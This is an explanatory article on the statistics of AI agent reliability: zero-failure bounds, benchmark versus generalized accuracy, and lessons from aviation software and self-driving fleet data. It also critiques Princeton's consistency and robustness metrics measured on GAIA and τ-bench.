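Pan and colleagues use incident narratives only to classify causes, and decline to calculate failure rates from them. They consider a registry of agent incidents useful for finding similar cases, and want a repository that records each failure along with the amount of use, software version, tools, memory and policy settings. The DR-AIR repository, which supplied the California data, has no such records for language-model agents. Buyers can look up failure rates per mile for several self-driving fleets, but will have little besides anecdotes and test scores for agents in real use until someone collects these records.

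## How much testing a reliability figure needs

A test without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and the limit depends on the number of trials. Suppose the city's parking agent handles 100 test requests without a mistake. A failure rate of 1% is still quite plausible, because an agent with that rate would have a 37% chance of handling all 100 correctly. A rate of 5% is very unlikely, because the chance would then be only about 0.6%.

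### The zero-failure bound

To find the highest failure rate q that remains plausible after n independent trials without a failure, statisticians usually set the chance of such a record, (1 − q)ⁿ, equal to 5% and solve for q:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so this value is the 95% upper limit. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is about 3/n when n is large. The table gives the number of clean trials a claim needs at three confidence levels.

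| Claimed maximum failure rate | Trials at 50% confidence | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Reliability figures from different industries can be hard to compare because they use different confidence levels. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, notes that many fields use 95% or 99%, but that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. If a system completes 693 trials without a failure, that supports a claimed failure rate of at most 0.1% at 50% confidence, but only at most about 0.43% at 95% confidence.

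These numbers apply only if no trial fails. A single failure raises the requirement for a 0.1% claim from 2,995 trials to about 4,740. To have a good chance of passing, a system also needs a true failure rate well below the claimed one. If its true rate is exactly 0.1%, it will complete 2,995 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, it needs a true rate of about 1 in 28,000.

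Some current agent benchmarks are very small by this measure. A perfect score on 26 tasks rules out only failure rates above about 11%, so the agent could still fail one customer in ten. A perfect score on 165 tasks lowers the limit to about 1.8%.

The limit is even weaker for part of a test. In the one-week trial described earlier, the parking agent handled nine kinds of refund request correctly ten times each. Ten trials of one kind without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% on that kind. Pooling all 90 trials gives a limit of 3.3%, but only for the average across the nine kinds, and the rate for one of them could be much higher.

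### Repeated runs and new tasks

Developers can easily produce more trials by running the same tasks again, but this may not lower the limit. Ten runs of a 26-task benchmark give 260 results. With no failures, the formula gives a limit of 1.1% instead of 11%, which is correct if the agent fails at random, with the same probability on every task. But if the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, the nine extra runs add no information about tasks outside the benchmark, and the limit stays at 11%.

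Most agents are probably somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for such cases. With m tasks and k runs of each, the results are worth about

mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent trials, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If ρ is 0.5, the 260 results are worth about 47 trials, and the limit is about 6%. A perfect score gives no information about ρ, however, because there are no failures to show whether they cluster on particular tasks. The cautious choice is then to count each task once.

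When there are some failures, a statistical model can account for repeated runs of the same prompt. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives each prompt its own baseline, so that several answers to one prompt count as related observations rather than as new items. Extra runs still improve the estimate of how the agent does on those particular tasks.

### Accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy beyond it

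*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes two things a benchmark score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those.

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly on every run and gets the other 40 wrong on every run. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with practically no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is much less certain, since another 200 questions of the same sort might have included more or fewer that it can't answer. The usual 95% interval for generalized accuracy runs from about 74% to 86%. A second model that always gets 168 right is certainly better on this benchmark, but the two models' intervals overlap a good deal. According to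 NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Evaluators often calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST finds that this method makes the confidence interval too wide for benchmark accuracy. The method is valid for generalized accuracy, though evaluators can narrow the interval by running each question more times.

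Keller and colleagues also try a third method, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which other fields use routinely but AI evaluators seldom do. In its simplest form, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − d,

where p is the chance that an AI model answers an item correctly, θ is the AI model's ability and d is the item's difficulty. An AI model with θ = 2 has an 88% chance on an item of average difficulty (d = 0) and a 50% chance on an item with d = 2. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates its spread from the data. To get generalized accuracy, the analyst averages p over the whole curve. If the standard deviation of the difficulties is 2, the example works out at about 78%, well below the 88% for an average item.

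This separates difficulty from ability because many AI models answer the same items. If nearly all of them fail an item, its estimated difficulty rises, and one more failure on it counts less against any particular model. Evaluators can add further layers, such as a difficulty for each group of items. To compare versions of Google's Gemini, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) uses a generalized linear mixed model with a difficulty for each of 428 items and for each of the nine subtests that contain them.

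Keller and colleagues tested their approach on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the three methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the simple average had the widest intervals and the GLMM the narrowest. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, and the estimated difficulty of the questions was only weakly related to the difficulty labels their writers had assigned.

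The GLMM can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of the models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on word problems about small data tables and the other on whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models' results were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. Adding questions would therefore improve the precision of the table score relatively more, while repeating runs would help relatively more with the logic score.

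The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, mainly about how difficulty is distributed. NIST acknowledges this and says evaluators can partly check them. A more serious problem for buyers is that the estimates apply only to questions "similar to those in the benchmark". Question writers rarely draw items at random from a defined population, and a population of similar exam questions differs from the messages a parking office receives. The GLMM also helps least when failures are very rare. If a model gets every item right, the ordinary estimate of its ability is infinite, and the evaluator is roughly back to the 3/n limit.

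### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Engineers met this problem long before language models, in software for aircraft and reactors. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

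Testers who fix each fault as they find it and project the improvement forwards still need long tests, because the faults that show up most often are found first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to appear. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, testers had run the system for 22 times its estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the system was more than three times as reliable, but the total running time had risen to 70 times the new mean. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the debugging records of six experimental programs to the aviation target and found that discovering the last bug necessary to meet it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

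Littlewood and Strigini also ask what an observer should believe about a program that has never failed. If the observer starts with no opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it will run for another t hours without a failure after t₀ clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. An observer would have to see a billion clean hours before giving the program a 50% chance of surviving another billion. This approach treats probability as a degree of belief, unlike the zero-failure bound, but Littlewood and Strigini note that the two usually give results within a factor of ten of each other.

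A target as extreme as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour can be necessary. At that rate, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years at about 10%, and an aircraft has many critical systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest integrity level, but also says that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The upper end of that level's band for continuous use is 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and demonstrating it at 95% confidence would take about 34,000 years of running without such a failure.

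Kalra and Paddock apply the argument to cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. The required distance is much longer if some failures occur and the tester wants a precise estimate or proof of an improvement.

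| Miles needed | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate this rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% lower, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

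The mileage grows quickly as the improvement shrinks. If self-driving cars reduced deaths by 5% instead of 20%, the last test would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because they calculated them as if the human rate were known exactly, although it changes over time and drivers don't report every crash.

### Evidence beyond direct testing

Because of these limits on what direct testing can show, people usually add other evidence. A more general version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula includes prior belief. In a simple case, prior belief in a system has the same effect as having already watched it run for b hours without failure. After t₀ hours of failure-free testing, the probability of another t hours without failure is then (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t). If someone wants a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours and will test for only 1,000,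 nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior belief, b.

That belief needs its own evidence, and a developer's track record provides only limited support. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine successes, this is 91%, which leaves a 9% chance that the new system misses its target. The calculation also assumes that the new system is similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between software products.

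Experts can supply judgement where records are short. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain important, since people can rarely be certain of a reliability claim. But even a small doubt matters a lot when the claimed failure rate is low. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses and has no idea how often it fails if that is wrong. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next use could be about 1%.

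Accelerated testing tries to fit more use into less time. Butler and Finelli show that it can work when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can check each one quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure at the aviation target falls from 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second to 1.3 years for one with a single input a day. Flight controls get at least ten inputs a second, so accelerated testing doesn't help them, but many AI systems are closer to one input a day. An agent that handles one insurance claim a day could be tested on years of claims in an afternoon.

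Checking the answers is often the obstacle to testing AI systems. Butler and Finelli warn that deciding whether each answer is correct can take longer than producing it. If a clerk needs five minutes to check a refund, checking 29,956 of them takes about 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. A second AI model could check them faster, but its error rate would have to be very low, or its mistakes would outnumber the failures the test is meant to count.

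Targeted testing saves trials by concentrating on hard cases. Suppose that 1% of parking requests involve double payments and that the agent makes mistakes only on those. After 299 clean tests on double payments, the failure rate on them is at most 1%, so at most 0.01% of all requests fail. Supporting the same claim with random requests would take 29,956 trials. The saving depends on knowing how common the hard cases are and on having found all of them.

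Pan and colleagues adapt accelerated testing to AI by increasing the rate of use, feeding in adversarial or corrupted inputs, or making the environment harsher. In mechanical engineering, engineers can usually predict a part's life under normal load from how it fails when overloaded. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software generally lacks such a relation, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under too much of some measurable stress. They therefore regard stress tests of software mainly as a way to find bugs. Language models are likely similar. An agent's failure rate on adversarial prompts may reveal a serious weakness, but nobody has a general rule for converting that rate into a failure rate on ordinary prompts.

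Simulation lets testers try situations that are too rare or dangerous to test on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is decent evidence about the kinds of crash that kill people now, if the simulated cars and drivers behave realistically. It is much weaker evidence about crashes that only a self-driving car would cause, because records of human crashes don't contain them.

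### What fleet data have added

The last alternative is to release the system and keep counting. Waymo's driverless mileage reached 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, an increase of about 51 million in three months. That is more than the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required to show a 20% improvement in injuries, and Waymo's estimated reduction is much larger than 20%. For injuries, then, the fleet has largely overcome the obstacle they described. (They used national rates, whereas Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas.)

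Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and it counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries. A fairly precise estimate of its death rate would require 8.8 billion miles if that rate were the same as for human drivers. At the pace of the latest quarter, Waymo would need about 42 more years to reach that total, although the pace has been rising.

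Even the broader category's figures become uncertain for individual cities. Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in three of its five areas, so the zero-failure bound applies there.

| Area | Driverless miles | 95% upper limit, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
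| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Los Angeles, Atlanta and Austin. The record clearly supports a lower rate than the human one in Los Angeles, but not in Atlanta, where average human drivers would have about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without such a crash. Austin is borderline, because a stricter two-sided test would put its upper limit slightly above the benchmark.

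Fleet data also depend on operators publishing their mileage. IIHS notes that other operators of highly automated vehicles publish little or none, and that no national rule requires them to. The approach also exposes the public to the system before anyone knows its failure rate. Kalra and Paddock accept that some uncertainty will remain whatever developers do before release, and suggest pilot programmes with shared liability, along with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

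### How updates weaken old evidence

All of these methods assume the system under test is the one people will use. Littlewood and Strigini note that repairing a fault may introduce a worse one, with no limit to how much worse. To be confident that the new version is even as reliable as the old one was before its last failure, testers have to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

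After a small change to a system, some earlier test results normally still apply. In conventional engineering, a designer can replace one weak part, test it, and reasonably expect the rest of the machine to behave as before. But retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour on any input, so it is harder to say which results still hold.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, because separating them by release would reduce statistical power. The pooled figures are good evidence about Waymo's overall effect on safety so far, but they could hide a recent release that is worse than average. Waymo's growth limits this problem somewhat, since nearly a fifth of its total mileage comes from the latest quarter. Waymo relies on a separate safety assessment for each new release.

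Frequent updates can limit how much a smaller user can ever learn about reliability from experience. Suppose the supplier of the parking agent replaces its model every 30 days, and the city treats each version as new. At 200 conversations a day, a month without failures supports a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.05%. At 10 conversations a day, it supports only a claim of at most 1%, however many months the city waits. Rerunning a fixed set of tests after every update will catch some new faults, but the number of tests limits how much evidence they give about other tasks.

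### What this means for comparing domains

The city's three systems would build up evidence at very different speeds. The table assumes the daily workloads from the previous section, a month without failures, and disease in 2% of scans.

| System and failure | Use in 30 days | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Parking agent, any failed conversation | 6,000 conversations | 0.05% |
| Diagnostic model, any wrong reading | 1,500 scans | 0.2% |
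| Diagnostic model, missed disease | 30 scans with disease | 9.5% |
| Shuttle, any takeover | 3,600 miles | One per 1,200 miles |

The diagnostic model has the widest gap between its two limits, because only scans with disease can reveal a missed case. The hospital can close much of this gap by testing the model on old scans with known diagnoses, if they resemble those of its current patients. The city can add thousands of simulated conversations for the parking agent if it can afford to check them. It has no comparably cheap source of real crashes or crash-free miles for the shuttle. At 120 miles a day, the shuttle would have to run for 89 years without an injury to show that its injury rate is no higher than the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's study.

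A ranking by demonstrated failure rate would therefore favour systems that are cheap to test, even if the shuttle were the most dependable of the three. To use such a ranking, the city needs to know how many independent trials are behind each limit and which version of the system was tested.

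## Measuring consistency and robustness

Testers have to run each task more than once to find out whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails different ones each time. They can summarise the repeated runs in several ways, and the same runs can score 99% by one method and 8% by another.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two common summaries are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p,

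pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

The two agents with 60% accuracy from the first section show the difference. On a test of ten tasks, the steady agent always solves the same six and fails the other four, while the erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving each one.

| Runs (k) | Steady agent, pass@k | Steady agent, pass^k | Erratic agent, pass@k | Erratic agent, pass^k |
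|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.9999 | 0.006 |

pass@k suits work in which someone can cheaply recognise a good result. A programmer can ask for five versions of a function, run the tests and keep a version that passes, and for that job the erratic agent is the better of the two. pass^k suits work in which every attempt reaches a customer.

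pass^k looks like the engineering formula for the chance of n uses without a failure, but it describes one task repeated k times, while a parking office receives a mixture. If five requests are random draws from the ten tasks, both agents have a 0.6⁵, or 8%, chance of handling all five correctly. The steady agent's pass^5 of 0.60 applies only when five drivers bring the same request.

### A score for consistency alone

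A low pass^k may mean that an agent is inconsistent or simply that it can't do the tasks. To separate the two, Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task t. A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half the runs succeed. With five runs, a split of four to one scores 0.36 and a split of three to two scores 0.04. The steady agent has a consistency of 1, and the erratic agent has (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

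The formula compares the variance between runs with the largest variance possible. A pass-or-fail result has a variance of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, so the score is 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)². The score also equals twice the chance that two runs agree, minus 1. Two runs of the erratic agent agree 52% of the time, which again gives 0.04.

The preprint of the study used a different formula. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public dashboard for the results, it estimated the variance with K − 1 in the denominator, where K is the number of runs, and divided it by p(1 − p). For any task with mixed results, this ratio was K/(K − 1), which is more than 1, so the consistency was negative and the software set it to 0. The score was therefore the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the version published at the machine-learning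 conference ICML in 2026 corrects it. But Princeton's *Methodology* page gives the old formula, so anyone who implements the metric from that page will get lower scores than the published ones.

Even the corrected score depends on the number of runs. Chance makes a few runs look more alike than the agent really is, and the expected score from K runs is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

The erratic agent would score 0.52 on average from two runs, 0.23 from five and 0.14 from ten, although its true value is 0.04. With one run, every agent scores 1. Princeton chose this version to describe the runs that took place rather than estimate a wider population of runs. That is reasonable within a study that runs every agent the same number of times, but published scores from studies with different numbers of runs are not directly comparable. A reader who knows the number of runs, K, can convert a published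 score, C, using (K × C − 1)/(K − 1), which equals the true value on average if runs are independent. For the erratic agent's five-run score, this gives (5 × 0.232 − 1)/4 = 0.04.

Outcome consistency depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. If an agent has the same chance of success on every task, its accuracy determines its consistency score, which is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.96 at 99%. The second parking agent described earlier was right nine times in ten on every kind of request, so it would score 0.64. The erratic agent scores only 0.04, though both agents spread their failures evenly over all tasks. Scores rise again as accuracy falls below 50%, and an agent that refuses every request gets a perfect score.

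Published scores on τ-bench, a simulated airline help desk, show that a model that fails about 80% of the time can be nearly as consistent as one that succeeds about 80% of the time. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83, while its *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 20.5% and a consistency of 0.76.

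### Measures from medicine and engineering

Doctors have long had to measure agreement when two radiologists read the same scans. If nearly all the scans are healthy, two careless readers who usually write "healthy" will agree most of the time. A standard statistic, kappa, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For an agent with accuracy a, chance agreement between runs is a² + (1 − a)². The steady agent has a kappa of 1, and the erratic agent and the second parking agent both have 0, so kappa does not automatically rise with accuracy as outcome consistency does. However, kappa is less useful when failures are rare. If an agent fails twice in 1,000 runs, its kappa depends almost entirely on whether both failures happened on the same task.

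Some health benchmarks give written answers partial credit instead of marking them right or wrong. They report worst-at-k, which is the lowest score among k answers to the same question, averaged over questions. Suppose a model answers a question about drug doses five times and scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Its average is 0.72, but its worst-at-5 is 0.1, which matters more to a patient who receives the worst answer. If scores can only be 0 or 1, worst-at-k is the same as pass^k. With partial credit, the two are comparable only if someone decides what score counts as a pass. Neither measure shows whether a model is inconsistent or bad at the task, since a model that scores 0.1 every time also has a worst score of 0.1.

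Engineers in older safety-critical industries usually require consistency rather than score it. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation rules that require flight-critical software to execute deterministically, and nuclear rules that set mandatory response times for digital computers in reactors. Software either meets such a rule or does not, so aviation has no figure to compare with an agent's score of 0.83. Process engineers come closer to a graded measure by tracking a control loop's variation on statistical charts.

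### Different routes and different costs

Two runs can reach the same result through different sequences of actions. Rabanser and colleagues measure trajectory consistency with two scores, one for which actions an agent takes and one for their order. The distributional score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a statistical distance, to compare how often each type of action occurs in each pair of runs. The sequence score uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer list.

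Suppose the parking agent looks up a fine, checks the payment, issues a refund and sends a message. In another run it checks the payment before looking up the fine. Both runs contain the same actions, so the distributional score is 1. Two replacements turn one list into the other, so the edit distance is 2 for a list of four actions, and the sequence score is 0.5. An auditor may care about the order if the rules require the agent to check the payment first. Otherwise the difference may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving trajectory consistency out where flexibility is useful.

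Resource consistency measures how much an agent's use of time, money and tool calls varies between runs. For each resource, the tester divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean, then averages these ratios and takes exp(−average). If the average ratio is 0.3, the score is 0.74. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (units of text) and 3 tool calls on one run, and 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on an identical request.

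Other teams may find these scores hard to reproduce because the published descriptions differ. The paper averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence, while the formula on Princeton's methodology page averages its square root. A divergence of 0.04 therefore gives a consistency of 0.96 under the first description and 0.80 under the second. The descriptions also differ on resource consistency, which covers only successful runs in the paper's appendix but all runs on the methodology page.

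### Robustness as a ratio

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing accuracy under some disturbance by accuracy in normal conditions, with a maximum of 1:

R = min(disturbed accuracy / normal accuracy, 1).

An agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% under a disturbance has a robustness of 0.9, and so does one whose accuracy falls from 10% to 9%. In 1,000 requests, the disturbance would raise the first agent's failures from 100 to 190 and the second's from 900 to 910. The ratio is suitable for comparing the share of successes that agents keep, but a buyer who pays for each failure also needs to know each agent's accuracy with and without the disturbance.

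When testers changed the format of the tools and data in τ-bench, Princeton's robustness score was 0.919 for GPT-5.5 and 0.938 for Claude 3 Haiku, so the older and much weaker model seems slightly more robust. In a set of 78 runs, these scores correspond to a fall from 62 successes to 57 for GPT-5.5, and from 16 to 15 for Claude 3 Haiku. One more failure would have put Claude 3 Haiku at 0.875, below GPT-5.5.

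The ratio also doesn't show changes that cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail two tasks it used to solve and solve two it used to fail, its robustness is 1, although four results have changed. Capping the ratio at 1 also biases it slightly downward, because an agent unaffected by the disturbance will sometimes do better and sometimes worse by luck, and only the worse results change its score.

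*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) proposes varying the strength of the disturbance, combining pass rates over k runs with graded levels of task change and infrastructure failure. Testing at several levels can show whether an agent gets worse gradually or fails suddenly at some point, which a single ratio can't. Evaluators still have to agree on what each level means, because a timeout in 5% of calls may be normal for a hotel-booking service but intolerable for an ambulance dispatcher.

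### How the Princeton team ran its study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University applied all these measures to 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, calculation or reading files, and the hardest take six or more steps. In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and a run succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. The team used 26 airline tasks that other researchers had checked for errors.

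The team repeated each task in normal conditions and then introduced three kinds of disturbance:

- **Wording.** GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- **Environment.** The software renamed fields, changed date and time formats, and wrapped replies in extra structure, without changing their meaning.
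- **Faults.** The software injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%, mostly timeouts, server errors and messages that the agent had sent too many requests.

Some paraphrases may change a question's difficulty. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase mentions the tower but asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. An accuracy ratio would then reflect both the agent's tolerance of untidy wording and the easier question.

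The fault test also seems much milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent would receive a fault on about 2% of calls. Over ten calls, it would have a 19% chance of seeing at least one fault, compared with 89% if every injected fault reached it.

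The number of runs is similarly uncertain. The paper describes five runs of each task, but the dashboard's τ-bench scores appear to come from three for most of the models with named results. GPT-5.5's 79.5% matches 62 successes out of 78, which is three runs of each of the 26 tasks. Five runs would give 130 results, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to 79.5%. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.829 also fits three runs, with mixed results on five of the tasks. If GAIA had five runs, some of the difference in consistency between the benchmarks comes from the number of runs. An agent with a true consistency of 0.60 would score 0.73 on average from three runs and 0.68 from five.

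### Accuracy rose faster than consistency

The table compares three newer models with older ones from the same product line. The GAIA figures are from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The τ-bench figures for Google are from Princeton's *Provider* page, and those for the older OpenAI model are from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Predictability here means the Brier score, a combined measure of how well an agent's confidence matches its results.

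| Models | Benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 33.2% → 62.8% | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.78 → 0.95 |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3% → 79.5% | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.69 → 0.84 | 0.92 → 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% → 79.2% | 0.70 → 0.75 | 0.64 → 0.80 | 0.87 → 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% → 80.8% | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.60 → 0.82 | 0.82 → 0.97 |
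| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% → 76.2% | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.71 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% → 82.1% | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.83 | 0.93 → 0.94 |

On GAIA, accuracy rose by 24 to 33 percentage points in these pairs, while consistency rose by at most 0.05. The same model's consistency can also vary considerably between tasks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench.

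Rabanser and colleagues report moderate gains in overall reliability on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's closed set of tools makes steady behaviour easier, while the open web gives an agent more ways to go wrong. They also mention differences in difficulty and test procedure as possible causes. The contrast is smaller for the pairs in the table, whose overall scores rise by 0.04 to 0.10 on GAIA and by 0.05 to 0.14 on τ-bench. But accuracy and reliability are only loosely linked on GAIA, where one agent with 26% accuracy has the same overall reliability score (0.82) as Gemini 3.1 Pro with 76% accuracy.

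Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton found that agents were more consistent from run to run in which actions they chose than in the order they took them. Averaged over GAIA and τ-bench, distributional consistency ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 across the 15 agents, and sequence consistency from 0.58 to 0.78. The researchers call this pattern "what but not when" and take it as a sign of unstable planning. Part of the gap is built into the measures, though, because runs with different actions also have different sequences. Costs varied more on GAIA than on τ-bench, and on GAIA most models' costs became less predictable as tasks got harder.

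Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Another likely reason is that a model counts as consistent if it fails the same tasks every time. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku solved only 12.9% of tasks, but its outcome consistency was 0.84, the same as that of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 79.2%. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku had similar outcome consistency, but their kappas differed a little more, at about 0.61 and 0.45. With only 26 tasks, even that difference is uncertain.

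The difficulty levels in GAIA give further evidence of this. As tasks got harder, consistency usually moved in one direction, up for some models and down for others. It was usually not lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, where one might expect results to vary most because an agent can sometimes solve them. Rabanser and colleagues think some models became more consistent on hard tasks because they nearly always failed them.

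### Wording caused more trouble than faults

Most agents coped well with faults and format changes. According to Princeton, 12 of the 15 agents had an average fault score of at least 0.95 across both benchmarks. The fault test was mild, which probably helped, but GPT-5.2 still had a fault score of 0.62 on GAIA, where faults reduced its accuracy from 33% to about 21%. Rabanser and colleagues also say that the tests covered few of the changes that agents meet in use, and did not include database migrations or new versions of a tool's interface.

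Paraphrases had more varied effects. On GAIA, prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the highest overall reliability there scored 0.77, so its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53% when the wording changed. On τ-bench, most recent models lost little accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading often leads to the same booking change. A misread GAIA question may start a different web search, and the error can grow with each step.

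Robustness on a customer-service test is weak evidence about an open-ended assistant, even when both use the same model. Any claim that a system is "robust to paraphrase" also needs a description of the paraphrases. The study used hurried, untidy English, and an agent that handles typos may still fail on a formal letter or a translated request.

### Calibration improved, discrimination less so

Newer models usually stated confidence closer to their actual success rates. But on GAIA they did not generally get better at telling their successes from their failures, and some got worse. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the calibration score on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, not far above the 0.5 expected from assigning confidence at random.

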